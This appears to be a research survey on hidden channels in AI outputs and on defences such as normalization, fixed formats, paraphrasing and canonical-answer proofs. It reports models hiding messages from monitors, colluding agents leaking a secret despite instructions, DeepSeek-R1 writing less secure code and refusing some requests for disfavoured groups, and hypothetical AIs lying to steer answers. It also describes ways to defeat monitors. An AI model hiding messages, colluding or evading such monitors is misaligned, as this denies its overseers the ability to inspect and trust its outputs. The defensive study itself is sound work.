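Those habits can depend on things that should not matter. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers added phrases about the customer, such as "run by Uyghurs", to the standing instructions and left the tasks unchanged. They tried 121 combinations of phrases and sent each task five times per combination, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

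Without added phrases, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities. When the code was supposedly for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. Each combination produced 250 programs, so this one produced 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. This was apparently the largest of many increases, so some of it may be luck. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

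The study has two weaknesses as evidence about accepted answers. First, an AI judge scored the code for security, although it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Second, the study ran no functional tests to determine which programs would have passed. One of the published examples was not valid code, but another was a working web app for a Uyghur group, and anyone could open the app's administrator page. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced much less severe flaws.

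CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate these groups with negative traits, which then affected its code. If so, the model disadvantages some customers though nobody intended it. In the workshop example, the equivalent would be an AI that schedules C's job later whenever the request mentions where C comes from. Every schedule would pass the verifier, so someone would have to compare many schedules with and without the mention to find the pattern.

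DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. Checks on delivered code would miss these refusals.

### How much current models can hide

Other researchers have measured what models can do when someone asks or trains them to hide information.

Results without special training vary a lot. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, asked three small models to hide short messages in ordinary replies and collected 7,200 texts. Under one of six rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 331 of its 400 messages. On one set of 158 texts with hidden messages, Gemini read 157, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one, so a monitor built on the wrong model could miss nearly every message. Some of Gemini's success was probably guesswork, because when the researchers changed one letter of the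 hidden message, Gemini still gave the original in 44 of 58 cases.

Hiding reasoning is harder than hiding a message. *NEST* reports that none of 34 models could reliably work out an answer while hiding the reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given four-digit sequences to hide, it got 92% of the individual digits right and the whole sequence right 54% of the time.

Training considerably increases how much information a model can hide. The models in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) hid one bit per token (a word or part of a word), a rate at which a 256-token reply could carry a whole encryption key. The models in *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) hid 32-bit secrets while their average benchmark scores fell by 0.8% to 6.4%. Tests of internal activity detected every model from the first stage of that experiment, so monitors that can look inside a model have an advantage over those that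 read only its output. Ordinary text has room for even more hidden information, as *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) shows. However, that paper uses a separate procedure to hide the text with the help of a language model, so it measures the capacity of text rather than what a model would do by itself.

### Has a model done this on purpose?

No documented case shows a model deliberately choosing among equally good verified answers to serve an aim of its own. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory game in *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). A sender sees one of four secret values and picks one of four faithful summaries of the same public report. A receiver then guesses the value. When GPT-5.6 Sol models played both roles, the receiver guessed correctly 95% of the time after repeated rounds, compared with 25% by chance, even though the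 sender was told to keep the value confidential.

In a second version, the sender wrote its own messages and a monitor screened them for disclosure and codes. The monitor approved all of the final messages, and the receiver was right 98.8% of the time. A receiver that got the same messages but had no memory of earlier rounds was right 26.2% of the time, little better than chance. With four equally likely values, 98.8% accuracy means each message carried at least 1.9 of the two possible bits, nearly all of Dalrymple's tentative daily budget. The channel formed even when another model paraphrased every message from the start.

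The sender in this game steers against an explicit instruction, but the researchers supplied the motive by giving the pair the task of earning a team score that rose only when the receiver acted on the secret. It is unclear how much the sender planned. Even when the researchers erased its memory after every round, it kept using one particular sentence for one secret value, and accuracy stayed above chance. Results varied between models. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the sender, the receiver was right 96.2% of the time. With Claude Opus 5, information got through in only three games out of ten, and with GPT-5.6 Luna the receiver stayed near chance.

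The covert underperformance that OpenAI reported in November 2026 is a different behaviour, because there the quality of the model's work itself fell.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that steering doesn't happen, since finding it usually requires a guess about the hidden objective. Suppose the ten-job workshop's AI puts C first on 50 of a year's 250 mornings instead of the expected 25. Someone who already suspects that the AI favors C can count those mornings, and random choice would produce that many in only about two years out of a million. Someone without that suspicion would have to test many patterns, and if they tested a million equally rare ones, one or two would appear by chance. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the political biases it studied were somewhat easy to anticipate and therefore easier to prove.

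## How much does putting answers into a standard form remove?

Many of the ten-job workshop's 1.8 million accepted schedules are equivalent in practice. Five of the jobs (F to J) are identical, so if F runs at nine and G at ten, swapping them makes no practical difference. The AI can still send a message through the order of these jobs. Normalization prevents this by replacing each answer with a fixed representative of all the answers equivalent to it.

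### Sorting the identical jobs

People first have to define when two answers are equivalent, meaning that they differ in form but behave identically for the purpose at hand. In the workshop, two schedules are equivalent if rearranging jobs F to J among their slots turns one into the other. People then choose a representative of each equivalence class, the set of all answers equivalent to a given one, such as the schedule in which F to J run in alphabetical order. Finally, a program that the AI can't influence replaces every answer with its class's representative before anyone sees it. In the workshop, the program relabels the first of these identical jobs F, the second G, and so on.

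The AI can then choose only the class, because every member of a class is converted to the same schedule. Five identical jobs have 5! = 120 possible orders, so each class has 120 members and there are 1,814,400 / 120 = 15,120 classes. The maximum information the AI can send in one schedule falls by log2 120 = 6.9 bits, from 20.8 to 13.9. Over 250 working days, the AI can still send about 3,500 bits, enough for thirteen 256-bit encryption keys instead of twenty.

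The way the AI writes down the schedule can hold more hidden information than the choice of schedule itself. If it returns ten lines of text, one per job, and the check accepts them in any order, the order can carry another 21.8 bits. Sorting the lines by time slot removes those bits. If the check also ignores blank spaces, the AI can add any number of them, so the hidden message can be any length unless a program strips them out.

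| Form of the schedule | Different answers | Bits | Bits needed to put C first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten lines in any sequence | 6.6 trillion | 42.6 | 3.3 |
| Lines sorted by time slot | 1,814,400 | 20.8 | 3.3 |
| Identical jobs sorted as well | 15,120 | 13.9 | 3.3 |

The last column never changes. C still goes first in a tenth of the classes (1,512 of 15,120), so an AI that favours C can keep putting it first every morning. Equivalent answers have the same effects by definition, so normalization can't reduce steering through ordinary effects, though it does reduce the room for hidden messages.

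### Fixed formats

A fixed format, or schema, applies the same idea to everything around the content. In Tailor's protocol for messages between AI agents, each message has an envelope with set fields for the text, metadata, calls to software tools, timing and actions. Without a schema, an agent reporting a tool, a priority and a decision could list the three fields in six orders and call the tool "report" or its alias "notify". Choosing among the twelve resulting versions of the report could convey 3.6 bits.

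The verifier puts the fields in one order, writes numbers to one precision and refuses names that are not on a fixed list. It accepts a message only if the message follows the current policy, uses the scheduled public random numbers, continues the accepted record and comes with a valid proof. By Tailor's upper bound, the accepted messages leak at most what the remaining choice of content leaks, plus the allowances for whatever the format doesn't control.

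In tests with small open models, a decoder that read raw messages guessed the hidden information correctly 31.5 percentage points more often than chance. A fixed format alone reduced this advantage to zero and raised the score for useful work from 0.705 to 0.900. Tailor's lower limit of about log2 of the number of valid alternatives means the advantage can't be zero in general. Consistent with that limit, the decoder's advantage in a broader set of runs was 2 to 4 points for summaries and group decisions, where there was little to choose, but 35 points for planning and negotiation.

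The format check takes very little time, but the proofs are slow. The median delay was 27.5 seconds when every message had a proof. When only about one message in six had a proof, the messages without one took a third of a millisecond.

Tailor's verifier normalizes a message first and then checks the result. The workshop should do the same, because otherwise a bug in the sorting program could put B ahead of A after the schedule had passed. Any later change, even one made by a translation program or a human editor, can reopen the channel, so the changed message has to go through the verifier again.

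### Fifteen hiding methods

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested normalization against a wider range of ways to hide information. The monitor examines everything an AI agent sends out, and each stage of normalization treats more outputs as equivalent. The first strips invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and sorts the fields of structured data. Another collapses repeated spaces and punctuation. A third converts synonyms, contractions and passive sentences to one standard version. A language model can do this last step by rewording the whole text, but Metere left it out of the tests because its output varies.

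Metere wrote fifteen programs that hide messages in text, timing, images or sound, each with a matching decoder. With every stage of the monitor active, fourteen of them transmitted nothing. The fifteenth hides its message in the average brightness of a series of images. Giving every image the same brightness would ruin them, so the monitor rounds brightness to one of eight levels, which still lets through up to 3 bits per image.

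The weaker default setting alters messages only where the change can't harm legitimate content, and removes an average of 60.2% of the capacity of the text and timing channels. Messages hidden in spaces, punctuation or synonyms got through in full, although the monitor flagged all of them. The stronger stages would also alter some legitimate messages, such as those containing code or carefully formatted tables.

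The fourteen zeros apply to those particular programs and don't rule out messages hidden in the text, images and sound. One program hides its message in the lowest bit of each colour value in an image, and a cleverer version uses the second-lowest bit, but the monitor erases both. Metere concedes that a sender who used the third-lowest bit would get the whole message through, and that erasing this bit as well would double the largest change to the image.

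One of the fourteen results also looks too strong. Four images can arrive in 24 different orders, so their order can carry up to 4.6 bits. The monitor sorts them by a hash, a number computed from each image's content that changes unpredictably when the content does. Metere argues that the sender would have to break the hash function to get around this. But a sender that controls the images can keep making tiny changes to them and recomputing the hashes until the images sort into the intended order. For four images, this takes about 24 attempts. A sorting rule has to use something the AI can't adjust, such as job numbers that the workshop assigns.

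### Rounding the answer

Rounding the brightness of an image, unlike sorting identical jobs, merges images that look different. This is called coarsening, and it removes more bits than normalization but also loses some useful detail.

The workshop could ask the AI only which jobs run in the first five hours and let a foreman decide the order within each half of the day. The AI would then have 24 possible answers (4.6 bits) instead of 15,120. (Assigning each of A to E to one half gives 32 combinations, but eight are invalid because they put B in the first half and A in the second.) The AI could no longer make C go first, but it could still put C in the first half every day. The workshop would also lose the benefit of whatever the AI knows about good orders within each half.

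*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a language model in protected hardware. The model reads private data, such as a person's purchases, and issues a credential, such as a score for how much the person knows about electronics. A website that asks for the credential sees only the score. But the website may also have supplied the model's fine-tuning data, which it could have used to train the model to hide a private fact in the score.

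In their experiment, scores run from 0 to 100, and any score within 5 points of the honest model's counts as valid. The dishonest model makes the last digit 0 for one answer to the private question and 5 for the other. It can always do this with a valid score, because eleven consecutive numbers include every last digit. In practice it did this poorly. The last digit revealed a person's gender in 55–65% of cases and whether the person had bought a certain doll in 45–55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the 5-point limit, the rates were 97–100% and 85–95%. Breckenridge and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence of privacy, since better attacks may exist and leaks add up when a person gets many credentials.

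One suggested countermeasure is a coarser scale of 0 to 10. This helps but can't close the channel, because being within 5 points of each other doesn't make scores equivalent. If X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z, then X must be equivalent to Z. But 50 is within 5 points of 55, and 55 is within 5 points of 60, while 50 and 60 are 10 points apart. Any rounding rule therefore has to put a border somewhere between two scores that are both acceptable.

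Suppose the honest score is 57 and all scores from 52 to 62 are valid. The model's choice among these eleven scores can carry up to 3.5 bits. If a trusted program rounds the score to the nearest ten and divides by ten, 52 to 54 become 5, and 55 to 62 become 6. Almost any honest score leaves two possible results like this, because eleven consecutive numbers always fall into two neighbouring groups of ten. One result is even and the other odd, so the model can still send one bit, enough for a yes-or-no fact. Breckenridge and colleagues recommend removing private details from the input where possible, because the model can't reveal details it hasn't seen.

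### Answering questions instead of showing the solution

Even when people know exactly which solutions count as equivalent, it can be hard to compute a representative. For such cases, Dalrymple suggested keeping the solution in a box. Users never see the solution and can only ask questions about it, such as what to do next. Before the box answers, the user has to prove that the answer would be the same for every equivalent solution.

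In the workshop, "Which customer's job runs at nine, if any?" is an acceptable question, but "Does F run before G?" is not, because the answer to the second differs between equivalent schedules. To prove that a question is acceptable, the user has to show that swapping F and G in a schedule never changes its answer, and likewise for G and H, H and I, and I and J. These four swaps are enough, because combinations of them produce all 120 arrangements.

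The box must store one solution before the first question arrives, and trusted code must give the answers. Otherwise, the AI could adapt its answers to what users ask. If users ask enough questions, even a perfect box is no stronger than normalization. For example, ten questions, one per time slot, reveal the whole class and therefore all 13.9 bits.

The box is most useful for computer programs. Suppose two programs count as equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input. Users could then run the program on inputs of their choice without seeing its code. The outputs can't reveal which of the equivalent programs is in the box, so no one has to find a standard form for the code. The box would have to return every result after a fixed delay, since equivalent programs can differ in speed. Users would also be unable to read, repair or improve the program, which is a serious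 drawback for most software.

### Rewording free text

Ordinary text has no agreed standard form, so researchers approximate one by having a second model paraphrase it. They hope the paraphrase keeps the meaning but removes any message hidden in the choice of words.

Early results were encouraging. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built six schemes for hiding information in answers, most of them using GPT-4. In one, the model began its answer by giving its age as a number from 0 to 63, which carries 6 bits. In another, it chose one of sixteen opening sentences, which carries 4 bits. The weaker GPT-3.5 then paraphrased each answer. Under the best conditions, the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it, which removes a made-up age. No scheme then conveyed more than 3 bits per kilobyte on average.

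At that rate, hiding a 256-bit key would take about 85 kilobytes of text, or some 14,000 words. But the figure dates from 2023, and it is a limit on what models can hide only if no model can do better than the schemes the researchers built.

Anwar and colleagues later compared codes hidden in a text's formatting, wording and meaning. They trained a model to summarize loan applications and secretly encode whether the applicant was English or Welsh, using two codes of each type. A formatting code might put headings in capitals for one nationality and lower case for the other, and a wording code might use "employment" for one and "job" for the other. One code based on meaning gave English applicants a neutral assessment and Welsh applicants a sceptical one. A mild paraphraser failed to remove five of the six codes. A more aggressive one weakened them but also damaged information relevant to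 the loan decision in 12–24% of the summaries.

Messages in the meaning are the hardest to remove, because a good paraphraser is supposed to preserve the meaning. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, had models hide one bit in each step of their written reasoning. For a 1, the step pointed out a way in which the current approach could fail, and for a 0 it didn't. A text had room for about 4 to 6 bits, and the final answers barely changed. For comparison, the same models also used a code based on set phrases. The table gives the range across four models of complete messages that got through an ordinary paraphrase:

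| Test questions | Code based on reasoning | Code based on set phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science (GPQA) | 89–99% | 76–90% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 30–86% | 12–78% |

The reasoning code did better with every model on both tests. But the right-hand column is just as worrying, because a paraphraser should remove set phrases. Paraphrasing's success in 2023 evidently depended a lot on the schemes, the texts and the instructions to the paraphraser.

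Zhou and May then told the paraphraser which behaviour carried the message and asked it to remove that behaviour. On the science questions, the share of complete messages that got through fell from 99% to 41% with one model and from about 90% to 20% with two others. The receiver misread 27–37% of the individual bits. If the paraphraser had removed every warning about failure, the receiver would have read every step as a 0 and misread about 47% of the bits, the share that were ones. So some of the signal survived even though the defender knew the code, which a real defender would have to guess.

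Removing the written reasoning is no solution, because it lowered accuracy by 20–33 points on the science questions and by 28–43 on the mathematics. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) had already called paraphrasing insufficient because it leaves the choice of meaning open and often makes the work worse. In Tailor's comparison, paraphrasing reduced the decoder's advantage only from 31.5 to 24.1 points, and a fixed format did much better. People who can ask for a filled-in form instead of an essay should probably do so.

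### Fresh random values in transit

Sometimes any member of a class would work, but always using the same one would be dangerous. For example, a computer opening a network connection chooses a starting number for counting the data it sends. The choice has no meaning, so a hostile program could use it to send a hidden message. A standard starting number would close the channel, but attackers could then predict the number and take over the connection.

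*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device called a warden that deals with this problem in the traffic of AI computing clusters. The warden replaces such numbers with random ones that it prepared through a coin-flip protocol before the data arrived. It also changes the timing of data packets, because the intervals between them could carry a message too.

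Cryptographers call a go-between of this kind a reverse firewall because it protects the owner's secrets from the device, whereas an ordinary firewall protects the device from the outside world. *True2F* (2018) applies the idea to the small security keys used to log in to websites. The key proves its identity by signing a number from the website, and each signature depends on a random value. A tampered key could choose that value so that its signatures gradually reveal its secret. In *True2F*, a go-between takes part in the signing, so the key can't control the value alone.

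The design is meant to provide exfiltration resistance, meaning nobody can feasibly distinguish a tampered key's signatures from an honest key's. The definition covers only keys that never make signing fail, because failures at chosen moments would themselves carry a message.

In the workshop, a trusted program could shuffle the identical jobs F to J at random instead of sorting them. This would remove the same 6.9 bits, because either way the AI does not choose their order. This method suits cryptography unusually well because the mathematics specifies exactly which values are interchangeable.

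### Where normalization stops

No perfect normalizer can exist for computer programs in general. It would give two programs the same standard form exactly when they were equivalent, so we could use it to check whether any two programs are equivalent. We could then find out whether a program P ever stops by writing a program Q that runs P silently and then prints 1, and comparing Q with a program that runs forever and prints nothing. The two are equivalent exactly when P never stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every P, whether P stops.

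Practical normalizers can rename variables, standardize the layout and sort instructions whose order clearly doesn't matter. They will miss some equivalences, which leaves the AI some extra bits of choice but does no other harm. Treating different programs as equivalent is worse, because it may break working code. Checking the normalized program again catches this only if the specification covers the affected behavior.

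People also have to trust the normalizer. A program that sorts ten jobs is easy to trust because someone can read all of it in a minute. A paraphrasing model is much harder to trust. Roger and Greenblatt need one that is too weak to recognize a hidden message and pass it on, yet good enough not to spoil the answer. These requirements will conflict more as the models that write the answers improve. Metere adds that the text may contain instructions that take control of the paraphraser. Metere's monitor also lets text through unchanged when the paraphrasing model is unavailable, so an attacker can disable the defence by making the model fail.

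The most important limit is that differences between accepted answers can matter to the people who use them. Suppose jobs F to J make the same part for five different buyers. Sorting them alphabetically would serve F's buyer first every day, and the choice would pass from the AI to whoever wrote the sorting rule. Similarly, a normalizer should not merge a secure program with an insecure one just because both pass the functional tests. The workshop's 15,120 classes differ in when five customers get their jobs done, so a rule that picked one schedule from them would determine whose job comes first.

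## Can the checker demand one canonical answer?

People can take the choice away from the AI by fixing a rule, before they ask the question, that picks one accepted answer as the canonical answer. If the checker accepts only that answer, the AI has N = 1 and its choice carries log2 1 = 0 bits. Such rules are easy to write. For example, "take the first accepted answer in alphabetical order" works for almost anything that people can write down. Checking is the hard part, because the checker has to confirm both that an answer is correct and that no other correct answer comes before it.

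### Questions that have only one answer

Some questions need no rule for choosing an answer because only one answer is correct. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, give the example of the whole-number square root of n, the whole number x such that x² ≤ n < (x + 1)². If n is 30, only 5 qualifies. The specification determines the result but allows any method of computing it. "How many orders of the ten jobs put A before B?" also has only one correct answer, once people have agreed how to write numbers.

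Yes-or-no questions work similarly. If people only want to know whether a theorem is true, a trusted program can check the AI's proof, report "proved" at a fixed time and delete the proof. Nobody will read anything the AI may have hidden in it. The AI can't get a false theorem past the program, so its only choice is whether to hand over a proof it has, and that choice conveys at most one bit.

This method deletes the proof, which may be worth more than the verdict. A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* pointed out that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also made great progress on the modularity conjecture, a deeper problem that mathematicians settled in full a few years later. Once the proof is deleted, nobody can catch a mistake by the checker, so it would be wise to run a second, independently written checker first. The method also doesn't help the workshop, which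 needs the schedule itself and not just confirmation that one exists.

### Building an answer out of yes-or-no questions

Christiano's 2010 proposal extracts the whole answer through a filter that outputs only yes or no. The owner of the bottle uses a new genie for each question. The first genie has to find a proof one bit long, the next a proof two bits long, and so on until one succeeds, say at 1,000 bits. The owner then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the filter outputs yes, the owner next asks for one that begins with 00. If it outputs no, the proof must begin with 1, so the owner next asks for one that begins with 10. Each time, the genie has to give the filter a complete proof, but the filter reveals only whether it received one.

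After about 2,000 questions, or two per bit, the owner can write down the whole proof. No genie picked this proof; it is the shortest one the genies could find and the alphabetically first of that length. Christiano also sketched a much faster version of this procedure that uses random constraints, which the next section covers.

No genie picked the answer if they all answered honestly. Suppose the workshop builds its schedule by asking first for a valid schedule that begins with A, then for one that begins with A and B, and so on. Honest answers lead to the schedule A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J. But an AI that favours customer C can falsely claim that it found no schedule beginning with A. No valid schedule begins with B, so its next "no" is honest. It then finds one that begins with C, and honest answers from there on produce C, A, B, D and the rest in order, so one false "no" is enough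 to put C first. By choosing where to say no, the AI could reach any of the 1,814,400 accepted orders, so the questions alone remove none of its 20.8 bits.

The filter requires a proof for every "yes", so only a "no" can be false, and a false "no" looks exactly like an honest one. A commenter called apophenia raised this under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, noting that a genie that can lie in this direction can still communicate bits of its choosing. In the workshop, a trusted program could expose the lie by finding a schedule that begins with A, but for a hard theorem, nobody else can find the proof that the genie claims not to have.

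Christiano relied on incentives instead. The owner destroys every genie that produces a "no", including those that honestly failed. A genie that has a proof and cares about its own release above everything else will therefore hand over the proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the genies could cooperate without contact, since each can predict that the others are in the same position and will reason the same way. They would need a common plan, and another commenter suggested that they give only the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message. Genies following this plan would say no to every question that led to a different proof, so the owner would end up with the harmful one. Christiano replied that no genie would join in, because a genie that the owner destroys gains nothing from the others' success.

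That reply is correct if the genies want exactly what the story says they want. But the filter was meant to avoid trusting the genie, and the argument now depends on a claim about its motives. Christiano accepted this in a note added to the post, writing that proving safety would require a way to prove what a rational agent will do. For example, an AI might hold back an answer because it suspects it is in a simulation. Wei Dai later suggested that genies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew which ones would have to make the sacrifice. Christiano answered that the scheme doesn't work. Anyone who tried it today would probably use many runs of one model, and those runs seem especially likely to arrive at the same plan.

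Another suggestion in the comments was to ask the genie for a solution and a proof that no shorter one exists. Christiano thought this was too much to ask. He wrote that a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he doubted that they could prove they had found its shortest proof. Still, the suggestion addresses what is missing, which is a way for the owner to verify each "no".

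### Proving that an answer is canonical

Computer scientists have a rigorous version of this idea. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) considers a verifier with limited computing time that questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover may be dishonest, and the verifier can flip coins to make its questions unpredictable. A problem has a pseudo-deterministic proof if there is a rule that assigns one canonical solution to each solvable question, and a way of questioning the prover that meets these conditions:

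- With an honest prover, the verifier outputs the canonical solution with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier outputs either the canonical solution or a rejection with probability at least 2/3.
- If the question has no solution, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3.

Repeating the procedure makes the chance of error arbitrarily small. Apart from that chance, a dishonest AI can only make the verifier reject. The definition does not depend on what the AI wants.

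Goldwasser and colleagues' main example is graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, and the renaming is called an isomorphism. For example, a square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, can be matched to a square with corners a, c, b and d in eight ways that keep neighbours next to each other, so an AI that picks one can send three bits.

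The canonical isomorphism matches 1 with the earliest letter possible, then 2 with the earliest letter still possible, and so on. Here it matches 1 with a, 2 with c, 3 with b and 4 with d. The verifier can easily check that this matching is an isomorphism. The AI also has to prove that it skipped no earlier option, for example that once 1 is matched with a, 2 can't be matched with b.

To test this claim, the verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads, it takes the first square and marks points 1 and 2. On tails, it takes the second square and marks a and b. It then shuffles the names of the unmarked points and asks the AI which square it used. The AI can tell, because the marked points are neighbours in the first square and opposite corners in the second.

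Now suppose the AI wants to match 2 with d and falsely claims that c is impossible. The verifier marks either 1 and 2 in the first square or a and c in the second. Both pairs are neighbours, so after the shuffle the two squares look identical and the AI can only guess. Its chance of passing twenty such tests is about one in a million. The same test works on graphs with thousands of points, where, unlike with a square, only the AI can tell the two apart. The verifier can also run the tests for all the points at once, so the number of messages doesn't grow with the size of the graph.

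In another version, the AI gives the verifier a complete description of one graph's symmetries and proves it is complete. The verifier can then convert any isomorphism into the canonical one without help. This is normalization, except that the AI has proved which answers are equivalent. Both versions need coin flips that the AI can't see, not just ones it can't influence. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a version with public coin flips exists, but the known way to build it needs a far more powerful prover.

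### When the check is cheap

Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, looked for problems in which checking that an answer is canonical takes less time than finding any answer. For many of these problems, they use Christiano's series of questions, except that the AI also proves every "no". This works when there are short proofs both that a solution exists and that none exists.

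In the 3-SUM problem, for example, the task is to find one number from each of three lists of n numbers so that the three add up to zero. The AI sends the earliest such triple and three proofs: that no solution uses an earlier number from the first list, that none combines the chosen first number with an earlier second one, and that none combines the chosen first two with an earlier third one. Checking takes about n^1.5 steps, while the usual way of solving the problem takes about n². For lists of a million numbers, that is roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion.

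Linear programs are more useful in practice. The goal is to maximize a total, such as earnings, when the total and all the limits are weighted sums. Suppose the workshop has six spare machine hours to sell and customers C and D offer the same price. Every way of dividing the hours between them earns the same, so the AI could choose any of them. Goemans and colleagues remove the ties by adding tiny bonuses, for example a thousandth of a cent for each hour sold to C and a millionth for each hour sold to D. The only best solution is then to sell all six hours to C. The bonuses must be small enough that they never outweigh a real difference in earnings.

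The verifier can confirm that a solution is optimal without solving the problem. Every linear program has a second program, called its dual, and every permitted solution of the dual gives an upper limit on the total in the original. The AI sends a solution to both programs. If their values are equal, the original solution reaches the upper limit, so no other solution can have a higher total. With d variables and constraints, this check takes about d² steps, compared with about d^2.37 for the fastest solution method that Goemans and colleagues cite.

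### When no short proof is likely to exist

Many practical problems are harder. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give such a method for every problem in NP. Many scheduling problems with deadlines are NP-complete, and so is satisfiability, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true.

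Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if any NP-complete problem had a pseudo-deterministic proof with a constant number of rounds, as graph isomorphism does, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy sorts questions by how many layers of "there is" and "for every" they contain. "Is there a schedule that meets all the deadlines?" has one layer. "Is there a schedule that meets them whichever machine breaks down?" has two. "Is there a schedule such that, whichever machine breaks down, there is a repair plan that saves the deadlines?" has three. A collapse to the third level would mean that every question in the hierarchy could be expressed with three layers.

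The proof assumes that some rule picks a canonical solution for every satisfiable formula and that an AI can prove which solution it is. It then sets up a tournament among the satisfiable formulas of a given length. Each match joins two formulas with "or", and the winner is the formula that the canonical solution of the result satisfies, with a fixed rule to settle ties. In any tournament, at least one player loses to at least half of the others. The proof puts that formula on a list, sets aside all the formulas that beat it, and repeats with the rest. The number of formulas left halves each time, so a short list is enough for every satisfiable formula of that length to beat at least one formula on it.

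An unsatisfiable formula never wins a match against a satisfiable one, so the AI could prove that a formula has no solution by showing that it loses to everything on the list. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a well-chosen fixed string of coin flips can replace the verifier's random ones, which turns the exchange into a single written proof. Given one list and one string for each length, every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which would make the hierarchy collapse.

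Most theorists think the hierarchy doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved it. It would collapse completely if P equalled NP, meaning that a computer could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

The theorem applies to every possible rule, so replacing alphabetical order with a cleverer one would not help. But the verifier would fail only on some questions, so it may still work in easy cases. The theorem also doesn't rule out longer conversations. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, an AI can use the sum-check protocol to prove that its solution is alphabetically first. This protocol turns the claim that there are no earlier solutions into a claim about an enormous sum. In each round, the AI commits to a little more about the sum, and the verifier replies with a random number that fixes one more variable. At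 the end, only one value remains, which the verifier can compute without help.

The verifier's work stays manageable, but the AI's may become too hard. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a prover that can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. An AI that can find a good schedule may be unable to prove that none of the many earlier ones works, as Christiano said of the hundred mathematicians. The check would then reject an honest AI's answers, and people couldn't tell whether an AI was unable or unwilling to give the canonical answer.

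### Signatures with only one valid form

Designers of digital signatures have dealt with the same kind of channel since the 1980s. A signer uses a secret key to compute a number, the signature, from a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Many schemes also use a random number, so each message has many valid signatures, and the signer can hide information in the choice of signature. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* credits Simmons with discovering this in 1983. It proposes systems that provably lack such a channel, for uses like checking treaty compliance between countries.

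The simplest remedy is to use unique signatures, where each message has exactly one signature that passes the check for any honestly generated key. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) studies attackers who secretly replace the signing program with one that leaks the key. With unique signatures, the replacement is harmless as long as everything it outputs passes the check, because it can only output what the honest program would have.

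Allowing more than one valid answer can be enough to leak a secret. Ateniese and colleagues describe an attack on signature schemes that use a single random bit per signature, provided that someone who sees the signature can work out the bit. A tampered program uses the bit to leak the signing key, and users can't detect it. At one bit per signature, a 256-bit key could leak in 256 signatures.

Making the honest program predictable doesn't stop a tampered one from choosing among the accepted answers. Some signature schemes compute the "random" number from the message, so an honest signer always produces the same signature for a given message. The attack still works on some of these schemes because the check also accepts other signatures, which a tampered program can use. Likewise, removing the randomness from an AI model makes its answers repeatable but doesn't shrink the set of answers the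 checker accepts.

The guarantee for unique signatures assumes that every signature passes verification. A tampered program could produce valid signatures until it receives a secret trigger message, then output the signing key. A gate that checks each signature would block this output, but the program could then leak the key through the pattern of its failures. Ateniese and colleagues prove that a gate must shut down for good after the first invalid signature if it is to protect against every kind of tampering and still let honest signatures work.

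*Communicating Through Subliminal-Free Signatures* (Teşeleanu, 2021) describes similar leftover channels in three signing protocols that were meant to have no hidden channel. In these protocols, a warden helps create the signature so that the signer can't control it alone. The signer can still use a "fail-stop" channel by breaking off whenever it doesn't like the signature. The warden also gains some control over the signature, so a dishonest warden can use a "cuckoo's channel" to hide a message for a third party in it without the signer suspecting.

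### The refinement paradox

Software engineers met the problem in a different form. They often begin with a loose specification and then prove that a program refines it, meaning that the program does only what the specification allows. Such a program can still reveal information that the specification keeps hidden. The thesis *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces this observation to Jacob (1989) and its name, the refinement paradox, to Morgan (2009).

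In a very small example from Jaeger and Hardin, a specification requires an operation to return either "true" or "false", leaves open which, and does not mention any secret. A program that returns the bits of a private key, one per call, meets this specification, and its author can deliver it with a machine-checked proof of compliance.

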